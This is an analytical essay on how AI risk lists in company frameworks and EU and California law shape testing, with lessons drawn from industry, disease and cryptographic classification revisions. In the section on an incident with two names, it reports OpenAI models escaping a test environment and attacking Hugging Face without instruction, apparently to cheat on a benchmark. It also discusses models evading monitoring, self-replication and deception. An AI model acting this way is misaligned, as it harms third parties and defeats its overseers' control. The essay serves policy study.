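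Now suppose all three have missed a real danger, and each has an even chance of adding it. The chance that at least one does is 87.5 per cent. Lawmakers copy each other, which would bring both figures closer to 50 per cent, but at least one adding a missing risk would still be more likely than all three removing an outdated one. Multinational companies are therefore more likely to face outdated headings than the same gap in every jurisdiction. The European Code has a similar bias. Companies must take account of information from the AI Office and its scientific panel when they search for further risks. Officials can therefore draw attention to a new danger without revising the Code, but they cannot remove one of the four named risks that way.

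An outdated category does little harm if companies can comply with little effort, and the effort required depends on enforcement. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office accepts exploratory entries, the legal categories will have little effect on safety work and do little to lock anything in. If it demands measurable tiers for all four categories, companies will have to hire staff, build tests and collect results under those headings. That work would make the right categories more useful, but it would also make any wrong ones harder to replace.

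Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office needs more than access to documents, because companies still partly define the key terms of the rules it enforces. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

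SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, and the Code requires a log of how and why a framework has changed. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets both laws. If it drops another danger from the Preparedness Framework alone, neither rule appears to require an explanation. Reviewers would then learn why OpenAI's experts had stopped treating the danger as grave only if the company chose to tell them.

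## How a risk list shapes what is measured and what it misses

Much of the evidence for revising an AI risk list comes from tests that companies run on their own models, and companies mostly test for dangers they have already listed. The results build up a record of those dangers, which becomes a reason to keep them on the list, while even a serious danger that was left off may have no record at all.

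### From listing to evidence and back

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff first write a threat model for each Tracked Category, describing how the harm could happen, and an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group approves it. Staff then build or adopt tests. Before releasing any model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The committee reads the results and can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. If the model has reached a threshold, engineers build and test safeguards.

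OpenAI publishes results for each Tracked Category with every major release. Those results are the fullest evidence the company has when it reviews its list, and outsiders also rely on them to learn which AI dangers are growing.

The framework calls for study of dangers in the Research Categories but sets no thresholds for them. It does neither for dangers outside both tiers, although the company may deal with them elsewhere, as it does when it investigates influence operations. Companies do not usually publish how many people work on each category, so outsiders cannot tell how uneven the effort is.

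A listed danger can be downgraded even when it is tested for. In 2024, Anthropic reduced AI replication to a checkpoint after deciding that the original level did not call for stronger safeguards. But it is much harder to find evidence for adding a danger that nobody tests for than for removing one that is already tested.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an expert thinks there is an even chance that a certain danger is serious. If it is, a thorough test would reveal it eight times in ten and a quick look one time in ten, and neither gives false alarms. When the thorough test finds nothing, the chance that the danger is serious falls to

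(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent

When the quick look finds nothing, it falls only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47 per cent

We can conclude little from a lack of evidence about a danger that hardly anyone has studied. Cohere's policy comes close to ignoring this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the company leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity". Immature studies can miss a danger, so they are a poor reason to think it is small. They do give Cohere a better reason to delay writing a threshold, since it could not say what should trigger one.

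### Criteria that favour testable and sudden dangers

OpenAI's five criteria for a Tracked Category include measurability, which means OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The tests need not exist already, but people have to believe good ones are possible. That is easier to believe about a field where researchers have been writing tests for years.

The measurability criterion also combines how grave a danger is with whether this company can test for it. Leaving out a grave but untestable danger makes sense in a document about tests and thresholds, but it becomes a problem if officials elsewhere read the document as a list of the gravest dangers.

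OpenAI does not apply the criterion rigidly. It tracks AI self-improvement, although one sign of the highest level is that progress has already been much faster for several months. The Research Categories are also meant to help, because work on a danger there could make it testable. OpenAI says it would probably move self-replication to a Tracked Category if models became able to replicate and sustain themselves. The April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026, so no danger had moved up in seventeen months, but that is too short a time to conclude that none will.

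Listing a danger can also lead people to measure it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's tests of ten recent models, which measure how far one AI model can shift another's opinions. Newer reasoning models were markedly more persuasive than earlier ones, and a training method the team developed cut the shift by up to 62 per cent. Nobody knows how well a change in a model's stated opinion predicts a change in a voter's, so OpenAI could still say that the tests do not track severe harm. But the Shanghai team has a result it can try to improve, and a company that has dropped the category has less reason to work on reducing persuasion.

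The Frontier Model Forum favours dangers that strike suddenly or irreversibly, reasoning that developers usually get too little warning to respond after the harm begins and so have to prepare beforehand. However, the Forum also recommends using the same features to judge whether to formally include a newly discovered danger. A danger that was too slow for the first list will therefore look too slow for the next one, unless people come to see it as irreversible.

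OpenAI's criteria also cover harms that nobody could feasibly put right, so some slow dangers could qualify. For those dangers, the requirement that a risk be measurable is probably the greater obstacle.

### Whether companies look for dangers they have not listed

A company could correct for these biases by searching regularly for dangers outside its categories. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI checked whether companies promise to do so. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, and 100 per cent if the commitment could hardly be better. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team then weighted the criteria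 by importance.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent on processes for finding new kinds of danger, and most scored close to zero. Amazon and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, might turn up new risks. NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve companies described a process designed to find dangers outside its categories.

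Most companies also gave little explanation for the dangers they left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for giving reasons. OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a danger, but do not show how each excluded danger fails to meet those criteria.

The totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose criteria that they call aspirational. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would still score only 54 per cent. However, none of the twelve had made a good commitment on finding new dangers.

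The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers gave credit only for practices in the framework they scored, which was the May 2025 policy, not the 2026 rewrite. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. That help cannot explain the result on new dangers, where G42 did as badly as the rest.

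The legal documents may be better on this point, because signatories to the European Code must look for risks beyond the four named ones. But their search can inherit the bias of the sources they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness when there is little data behind it. It adds that AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most probable or severe ones.

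### An incident with two names

The history of psychiatry offers three signs of a bad category: overlap, a large residual class and unlike cases grouped together. Researchers can already check AI risk lists for these signs, although the evidence is thin. The best-known example of overlap is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit vulnerable software and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

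OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers considered it the first real case of loss of control. Both descriptions are accurate, because the models carried out a cyberattack and nobody had told them to attack that company.

Each name draws attention to a different failure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that earlier cyber tests and expert assessments had led people to expect models capable of such an attack. In that respect, the cyber category worked. The tests gave much less evidence about whether a model would use that ability without permission, in this case to cheat on a benchmark.

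OpenAI's Tracked Categories did not include loss of control. The closest categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, were Research Categories. In its August account, OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The harm therefore happened during a test for a listed danger, in an environment the company was not monitoring closely enough for a different danger.

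OpenAI had partly foreseen this. Its 2025 framework says that models able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. This is a concern about loss of control, although it appears under cybersecurity.

How officials classify such incidents affects later risk lists. If they record this one only as a cyberattack, it will strengthen the case for cyber tests and add nothing to the record on loss of control. Recording it under both headings would avoid that. One incident doesn't justify merging the two categories, since people direct most cyberattacks and an AI system could escape control without hacking anything.

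Research catalogues have a similar overlap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) puts the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons in one subdomain, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including weapons development and cyber offence, in another. The first covers what people do with a model, and the second covers what the model can do.

### What falls outside the headings

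Until somebody counts the serious AI incidents that fit none of the named risks, research catalogues are a rough substitute. In the 2025 update of their repository, Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,612 risks from 65 earlier taxonomies into 24 subdomains. When a risk did not fit the existing headings, they changed the headings.

Four of the 24 subdomains correspond closely to the risks named in the European Code. They cover cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues its own goals, and disinformation and influence at scale. Together they contain about 22 per cent of the entries.

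The entries count how often writers mention a risk, not how much harm it does, so the 78 per cent figure does not measure the share of danger that the Code misses. Toxic content accounts for 8 per cent of the entries, and cyberattacks and weapons for only 5 per cent. Many of the other entries concern serious matters, such as privacy and discrimination, that other laws address, whereas the Code's drafters wanted to cover the gravest dangers from the most advanced models.

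The repository gives stronger evidence that short lists have gaps. The average source mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 19. Only 5 per cent of the sources discussed harm from interactions among many AI systems. Drafters who start from one or two existing lists will probably miss many risks that others have already identified.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* catalogues 314 risk categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies. It draws on companies' rules for customers rather than their frontier safety frameworks, so its length is not directly comparable with OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. It does show that OpenAI and Anthropic have longer lists elsewhere, since each banned customer uses in over 70 per cent of the catalogue's 45 middle-level categories. Such bans are useful, but they do not require a company to test how much harm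 a new model could do.

Chinese drafters have also sorted the dangers differently. Two bodies under China's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as covering nearly thirty risks, including falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on AI, and defects that spread from openly available models into products built on them. The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer say that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules.

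Even so, the framework includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and discusses both at more length than the previous year's version did. Agreement between drafters with such different priorities is some evidence that these dangers belong on any list, but the evidence is weaker because the Chinese drafters could read the American and European lists first.

### Loss of control as a mixed category

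Loss of control may be an even more mixed category than CBRN. Liu and colleagues treat deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems as separate areas, each with its own tests. A model could pass a test of whether it makes statements that contradict its own beliefs under pressure but fail a test of whether it copies itself to other machines when threatened with termination, or the reverse.

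Grouping deception, self-replication and collusion under one heading may still be useful for safeguards. Good monitoring and isolation would help against all three, so a company might sensibly use the same safeguards for them while testing for each one separately.

That would not work for slower forms of loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides loss of control into sudden and gradual kinds. The gradual kind, which other writers call gradual disempowerment, would happen if people handed decisions to AI systems step by step until they could not take them back. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans, then all loans, and later dismisses the staff who knew how to assess them. Its competitors do the same to keep their costs down. The system might do its job well at every stage, and no model would need to deceive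 anyone or escape.

Testing a model before release would probably miss this, because the harm depends on what thousands of organisations do afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues say that capability thresholds are poorly suited to such harms, and give risks to fundamental rights as an example of dangers that a model's performance alone does not reveal.

Chin also includes environmental and geopolitical risk among six catastrophic risks. The other three (CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) are included because companies already test for them. Chin calls the existing ways of dividing up these risks "fairly subjective" and proposes describing each danger by seven features, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one system or many cause it, and whether it arises through a direct chain of events or through feedback loops. Psychiatrists did something similar when they began scoring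 traits as well as assigning diagnoses.

CBRN misuse, for instance, is intentional and direct, and Chin attributes it to people rather than to AI systems acting alone. Scoring every listed danger on these features would show whether they are all of one type, even if nobody had yet named what was missing. But a set of features doesn't determine when a company should stop a release, so Chin's scheme would be more useful for checking a list than for replacing it.

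A list might even move harm into the areas it leaves out. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to fixed categories, which reduces harm where regulators look and increases it elsewhere. A company might, for example, move a persuasive feature out of a model and into a separate product that falls under weaker rules. This is plausible, but Paz provides no data.

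### Why a short list may still be right

Testers are scarce. A team of 24 could assign six people to each of four dangers or one to each of the repository's 24 subdomains, but one person could hardly run a serious study of biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum defends special treatment for a few extreme risks partly for this reason. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

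A vague category also gives a company nothing to act on. If "concentration of power" were on the list, it would be hard to say which test result should make a company withhold a model. OpenAI similarly argues that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society. Legislators or competition authorities may well be better placed than an AI developer to deal with some of these dangers. But this justifies dropping a category only if one of them actually deals with the danger, and the company cannot guarantee that.

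Longer lists can also include worse categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* includes entries from Chinese policies, such as "subverting state power", and notes that forcing companies to prevent some of these amounts to censorship.

The best argument for the short lists is that some of the dangers they named have arrived. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. When Astra cast doubt on that for cybersecurity sixteen months later, the company already had tests and a threshold to judge it by, which nobody could have built from scratch in a few weeks.

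A company with a short risk list can still search broadly, for example by testing four dangers thoroughly and paying a few people to look for a fifth. The twelve frameworks were weak on searching for unlisted dangers, and longer lists alone would not have improved that.

### Telling a good focus from a self-confirming one

When judging a risk list, evidence from people who do not use it counts for more than further results from a company's own tests. The attack on Hugging Face therefore counts for more than a high score on a cyber test, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The list's focus is probably well chosen if hospitals, insurers, police forces and other outsiders mostly report serious harm of the kinds it names, but not if they keep reporting serious harm that fits none of its categories.

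Somebody would have to sort those reports, and researchers have done similar work on policy documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how a team matched over 1,000 documents to taxonomies of risks and other subjects. Such a map can reveal dangers that few rules mention but not which of them matter, so doing the same with incidents would be more valuable.

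Companies could also give a few unlisted dangers a serious test. Suppose 19 teams study listed dangers and report 38 worrying results, while one team studies an unlisted danger and reports two. The totals make the unlisted danger look minor, but both groups average two results per team. This comparison is imperfect, because the first team to enter a field finds the easiest problems and the results may differ in severity, but it is much more informative than comparing 38 results with none. Outsiders should choose at least some of the dangers, since a company might prefer those it expects to be harmless.

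If several thorough searches of this kind found little, that would be good evidence for the present focus. In the earlier example, a second independent, thorough test that found nothing would lower the chance of a serious danger from 17 to about 4 per cent.

Incident reports and model tests would not be enough to measure gradual loss of control, because it may involve no incident and no faulty model. Researchers would have to follow the organisations that use AI and ask, for example, how many banks could still assess a loan without it. AI developers cannot collect most of this information, and a trend would take years to appear.

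## How standards bodies replace old categories

A category can stay in use after it has been shown to be wrong, because people have built tests, forms and years of records on it, and a new category makes those records harder to use. Standards bodies, which write and revise shared technical rules and classifications, have worked on this problem for more than a century. Their methods differ in who starts the change, how long the old system keeps running, and whether people can still compare results from before and after the change.

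### Review on a fixed date

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, reviews each of its standards at least every five years. If the responsible committee has not started a review by then, ISO's central office automatically sends members a ballot. Members report whether people in their country use the standard, whether regulators refer to it, and whether it is still technically sound. The committee can then confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. ISO proposes withdrawal if fewer than five countries use it.

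ISO reports in the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)* that its reviews have no separate budget and take staff little time compared with writing standards. Too few members used to vote, so in May 2016 ISO made voting compulsory for members who take part in a committee's work. ISO says the main difficulty is that the quality of the answers depends on how well each country consults. A national body that consults nobody can still report that a standard is fine, so an outdated one can pass its review. But the review does require members to reconsider each standard every five years, whereas the US drug law of 1970 never required anyone to reconsider cannabis.

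Government statisticians in the United States, Canada and Mexico follow a similar schedule for the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which sorts businesses by what they do. According to the Census Bureau, they revise it in years ending in 2 and 7, and preparation starts well before then. In December 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets federal statistical standards, used *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024) to ask for ideas for the 2027 edition.

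Most of these revisions are small. The largest change in 2022 abolished the group for retailers without shops, such as online sellers, and moved them in with the shops that sell the same goods. The old group had separated businesses by how they sold, a distinction that meant less once ordinary shops sold online too. Canada also makes smaller changes between editions. Dorsett (2022), in *North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) 2022/2023 Revision and 2027/2028 Agenda*, calls this an "evergreen" approach and counts two such updates to the 2017 edition.

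### A new list with a bridge to the old one

The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) replaced the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), which the United States had used since the late 1930s. By the 1990s, services made up most of the economy but only 40 per cent of SIC's categories. In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget set up a committee to rethink the system, and NAICS took effect in 1997.

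The committee changed the principle for grouping businesses as well as the headings. NAICS groups all businesses by how they work, whereas SIC grouped some that way and others by who their customers were. For example, a shop that was open to the public but sold mostly to builders was a wholesaler under SIC but is a retailer under NAICS, because it displays its goods and attracts customers through its location.

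*Implementing a Major Revision to the Industry Classification System* (Walker and Jarmin, 2005) describes how the Census Bureau switched to NAICS. Of the 1,004 old industries, 614 fitted entirely inside one new industry. The other 390 had to be split, which produced 1,357 parts. The Bureau gave each unsplit industry and each part its own "bridge code", 1,971 in all. Metal mining services, for instance, had the old code 1081. Businesses that surveyed the ground for mines received the bridge code 108120 and the rest received 108110, because NAICS put them in different industries.

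Each bridge code belonged to exactly one old industry and exactly one new one, so the Bureau could add up the same businesses under either system. It published the results of the 1997 economic census, which covered 6.4 million establishments with paid staff, under both systems.

When an industry was split, the hard part was finding out which part each business belonged to. In December 1996 the Bureau sent a one-page form to 215,829 businesses with a single site, and 88.9 per cent replied. It asked companies with many sites to look up the codes on an insert, but at first it got usable answers for only 47 per cent of the sites it needed and had to make expensive follow-up calls. Officials were also still changing some definitions in August 1998, months after the Bureau printed its questionnaires. Congress provided little of the extra money the Bureau requested. The Bureau's regular surveys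 moved to the new codes between 1998 and 2001, so the whole replacement took about nine years.

Statistics from before 1997 were harder to convert. An analyst could apply the 1997 split of an old industry to earlier years, but the split changes over time. In 1997, computer equipment such as printers accounted for 93 per cent of the sales of the old "calculating and accounting machines" industry, and office machinery for 7 per cent. In 1975 the share of office machinery, which includes typewriters, must have been much higher. The economists Kimberly Bayard and Shawn Klimek therefore recoded the records of individual factories as far back as 1963. They could do this only because the Bureau had kept the original records as well as the totals.

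SIC is still in use. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses its codes to label the companies that file reports with it, and the Environmental Protection Agency's stormwater rules use them to define which industrial sites need permits. The Commission would gain little from relabeling companies, and changing the stormwater rules could alter who needs a permit and lead to a legal dispute. Twenty-four years after the switch, OMB (2021) was still asking for comments on updating one directive named after SIC and eliminating another.

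### Counting the same deaths twice

Dual coding means classifying the same records under both the old and the new system for a time. US health statisticians did this when they moved death records from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) in 1999. They recoded death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, under ICD-10. Software handled most of them, and about a fifth needed a person. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) covers the first 1.85 million of the 2.3 million deaths in 1996.

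For each cause of death, they calculated a comparability ratio:

C = deaths assigned to the cause under the new system / deaths assigned to it under the old system

| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.698 |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.834 |
| Cancer | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.007 |
| Septicaemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.195 |
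| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.554 |

Both columns count the same people, so only the rules can explain the differences. Pneumonia often kills people who are already ill with something else, and ICD-10 more often assigns such a death to the other illness. ICD-9 counted a death as Alzheimer's disease only after a definite diagnosis, so a certificate that read "Alzheimer's-type dementia" went into another category, while ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's.

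Without the ratio, the statistics for 1999 would have been badly misleading. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 30.7 per cent. Converting the 1998 figure to the new system gives

91,871 × 0.6982 ≈ 64,144

so the real fall was 0.7 per cent. The new rules also rearranged the ten leading causes of death. Alzheimer's disease, previously outside the list, entered at eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out.

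The ratio records only the net change, so a ratio of 1 could mean that nothing moved or that equal numbers moved in and out. It can also go out of date quickly. Doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more and more often in the late 1990s, and Anderson and colleagues thought that a ratio calculated from 1999 deaths could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. The CDC, the US public health agency, also warns that a ratio for the whole population may not suit a particular age group, race or sex.

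The recount was a small part of the work. A team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers and coding specialists needed over seven years to prepare the United States for the new edition.

### A worked example with AI incidents

Suppose a regulator has 60 incidents from one year that its old risk list classifies as cyber offence. A new list moves a case to loss of control if an AI system carried out the attack without instructions. Reviewers sort the same 60 incidents again, and 45 remain under cyber offence. The comparability ratio is

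45 / 60 = 0.75

The next year, the regulator uses only the new list and records 54 cyber incidents. Anyone who compares 54 with the earlier 60 sees a fall of 10 per cent. But in terms of the old list, 54 is

54 / 0.75 = 72

which is a rise of 20 per cent. Comparing the two years under the new list, 45 and 54, gives the same answer.

A ratio based on 60 incidents is much less certain than one based on 72,371 deaths. If each incident had a 25 per cent chance of moving, luck alone could easily produce a ratio between 0.64 and 0.86. The 54 new incidents could then correspond to between 63 and 84 old ones, so the number has still risen, but perhaps by only 5 per cent.

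The ratio could also change, as it did for Alzheimer's disease. If AI systems begin to act without instructions more often, a larger share of attacks will fall under loss of control. If that share rose from 25 to 40 per cent, the correct ratio for the second year would be 0.6, and the 54 incidents would correspond to 90. The regulator could avoid relying on an outdated ratio by coding every incident under both lists for two or three years, rather than doing so only once.

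Reclassifying the incidents would take little time. A reviewer who needed two hours for each of the 60 incidents would finish in three weeks. Test results would take more work because nobody can reclassify a score. If a company replaces its cyber tests along with its definition, it has to run the old and new tests on the same models to learn how the two compare. If recent models get nearly everything right on the old tests, the company would learn little from the comparison.

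### A deadline that moved

American hospitals and doctors kept using ICD-9 for living patients long after 1999. They use the codes to bill insurers, and a hospital and an insurer cannot easily use different ones, so the federal government had to set one date for everyone to switch. In January 2009 the health department chose 1 October 2013. The new version had nearly 70,000 diagnosis codes, compared with about 14,000 in the old one, and doctors' organisations protested about the cost of software and training.

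The department postponed the change to 2014. In April 2014 Congress postponed it again, to 2015, although the department had estimated that another year's delay would cost $1 billion to $6.6 billion. Much of this cost fell on organisations that had prepared on time, because they had to keep the old system running and later retrain their staff.

The switch on 1 October 2015 caused little disruption to payments, the problem people had worried about most. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, refused 10.1 per cent of claims in the first four weeks, against a usual 10 per cent. It had promised that for the first year it would not refuse doctors' claims just because a code was not specific enough, as long as the code came from the right family. The refusal rate does not measure whether the new codes described patients more accurately. Older medical records still use ICD-9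 codes, and the government published crosswalks for translating them.

The companies that converted the South's railway gauge in 1886 chose their own date and had a financial reason to keep it. A government deadline depends on officials who may change their minds. For example, in 2024 OMB revised the categories that federal agencies use for race and ethnicity. It later moved a deadline for agencies from September 2025 to March 2026 and then to March 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race*. The Census Bureau decided to keep the 1997 categories in its largest annual household survey, and a filing quoted in Anderson's discussion thread *The latest FRN on the ACS and PRCS* gives the second extension as the reason.

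### Retiring a standard in stages

The US standards agency NIST has set a date by which it will withdraw SHA-1, a hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. Computers use fingerprints to check, for example, that nobody has altered a signed document. This works only if nobody can produce two different files with the same fingerprint. NIST adopted SHA-1 in 1995, and ten years later researchers announced a serious attack on its ability to prevent such matches.

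NIST restricted the riskiest uses first. In 2006, it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use the newer SHA-2 family for them after 2010. Agencies could still use SHA-1 to check old signatures and for some tasks that the attack did not threaten. In December 2022, NIST announced that all remaining use for protecting new data would end by 31 December 2030. After that, the federal government will not buy security products that include SHA-1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*.

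SHA-1 will have lasted 35 years, 25 of them after the attack, but agencies had only about five years to stop using it for new signatures. SHA-2, which NIST had specified before the attack, was ready to replace it. NIST also ran a competition for a third family with a different design and published it in 2015 as an alternative, though agencies didn't need to switch to it.

Software developers do much of the work of replacing an old standard. *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, msirringhaus's request to the developers of Mozilla's security software, proposes to start removing SHA-1 well before the deadline because certification is slow and stored data still relies on it. NIST will keep the old specification available so that people can read such data. NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023) confirmed that the agency would remove SHA-1 from the current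 standard.

AI risk categories will rarely fail as clearly as a hash function, because nobody can demonstrate that "manipulation" is the wrong heading the way a mathematician can demonstrate that a hash function is broken. But a regulator could still follow the same steps. It could first stop applying a doubtful category to new models, keep it for reading older reports, and develop an alternative before it needs one.

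### Change that keeps the old rule

People who cannot replace a rule often change its effect in other ways. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe three of these ways in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). In layering, people add a new rule beside or on top of an old one. In drift, a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose. Their term for outright replacement is displacement. They argue that which of the four to expect depends on whether opponents can block a formal change and how much room officials have to interpret the rule.

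| | Little room to interpret | Much room to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

Classifications have changed through layering, conversion, drift and displacement. In April 2026, the US government layered a new rule on cannabis by moving medical products to a lower schedule and leaving the rest of the plant where it was. The treaty power it used is a case of conversion, because officials in the 1970s had cited the same treaty as a reason not to act. The old industry code for calculating machines had drifted by 1997, when it covered mostly computer equipment, and NAICS then displaced it. These types of change can also occur together. For example, the World Health Organization replaced its personality disorder types with a severity scale and layered the "borderline pattern" back on top.

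The table gives a rough forecast for AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk is precise, and both houses and the governor must agree to change it, so legislators worried about manipulation may find it easier to pass a separate law. Companies face few outside vetoes. Anthropic, for example, has displaced its safety levels and converted its automated AI research category by redefining it under the same heading. The European entry on manipulation is open to interpretation, so the AI Office could convert it or let it drift just by enforcing it more or less strictly.

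Revising categories gradually avoids the disruption of switching to a new system, but it makes reports from different years harder to compare. When NAICS replaced SIC, the break in the statistics was obvious. Readers get no such warning when a heading stays the same but its definition changes.

### What the AI lists already have

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international standards for managing risk. Companies revise their frameworks quickly, while the standards change too slowly for frontier AI. But the standards require organisations to keep checking whether their whole system works. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies hold regular reviews and also set clear criteria for when to update.

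The table applies the methods above to the AI lists. The costs are estimates from the older cases.

| Method | What AI lists have | What they lack | Likely cost of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | European Code, at least every two years; California, yearly, but only for which models and companies the law covers | A required decision on each category | Low: staff time and a consultation |
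| Bridge or crosswalk | Company documents that combine European and Californian definitions | A table from each old category to its successors | Low for wording; moderate if reviewers must re-sort old cases |
| Dual coding | Nothing required | Incidents and tests under both lists | Weeks of work for incidents; a second set of tests for several models |
| Deadline | Start dates for the laws | A timetable for moving to a revised list | Companies maintain two systems during the transition |
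| Dated retirement | Nothing required | Notice before a category ends, and a final set of results | One or two more years of tests |

Requiring a decision on each category probably brings the most benefit for the effort. ISO triggers reviews automatically but has people decide the outcome, and its experience suggests that this takes little effort and that voting should be compulsory. Letting categories expire unless someone renews them would be riskier, because a busy office could drop biological weapons from the taxonomy by missing a deadline.

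Retirement notices would mostly affect companies. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on the day it announced the change. A year's notice and a final round of tests could have shown outsiders how recent models scored before the measurements stopped. The European and Californian rules require companies to explain changes to a framework, but not to translate old results into the new categories. A short table attached to the explanation could be enough.

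Bridge codes would help most where drafters expect to disagree about a category. Reviewers could give each incident the most specific labels available, such as "nuclear" or "AI system attacked without instructions", then group the labels to fit any list of categories. They could count the attack on Hugging Face as cyber offence, loss of control or both without rereading the case. People would have to agree on the labels, though, and a feature the labels left out could not be recovered from them later.

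### The price of revising too often

Frequent revision can leave several editions in use at once. The Census Bureau expects most of its programmes to use the 2022 industry codes by the end of 2027, the year the next edition is due. One survey will move to the 2022 codes in 2028 and another in 2030. The Bureau will restate older figures where it can, but for some years users will have to check which edition each table uses.

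For AI safety, the most serious harm from replacing categories is that old and new results can no longer be compared, because the main question about a danger is often whether it is growing. Anthropic has defined automated AI research in at least five ways since October 2024. A finding that a model could not do the work of an entry-level researcher does not show how close it was to compressing two years of progress into one. If the definition changes with each new model, the test results cannot show a trend.

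Ratios can partly correct for changes in categories, but their errors add up over successive revisions. If each revision's ratio has an uncertainty of about 10 per cent and the errors are independent, a comparison across four revisions has an uncertainty of about 20 per cent. A real rise of 15 per cent would then be hard to distinguish from no change.

A simple calculation shows how the costs balance. Let K be the cost of one revision, including the lost comparability, and suppose that the yearly harm from an ageing list grows by h for each year since the last revision. Revising every T years then costs, per year on average,

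K/T + hT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2K/h). If K is 8 and h is 1, the best interval is four years, at a cost of 4 per year. Revising every year would cost 8.5, and revising every ten years would cost 5.8. In this invented case, yearly revision is worse than leaving the list alone for a decade.

The best interval falls to two years if dangers shift four times as fast, so that h is 4, or if bridge codes and dual coding cut K from 8 to 2. Spending money on comparability therefore makes it worthwhile to correct a list more often. When K grows instead, corrections may become less frequent. The United States changed to a new ICD edition for death records about every ten years until 1979, but it kept the ninth for twenty years and has used the tenth since 1999. Rising switching costs are a likely reason, since each edition has more software, staff and records built around it.

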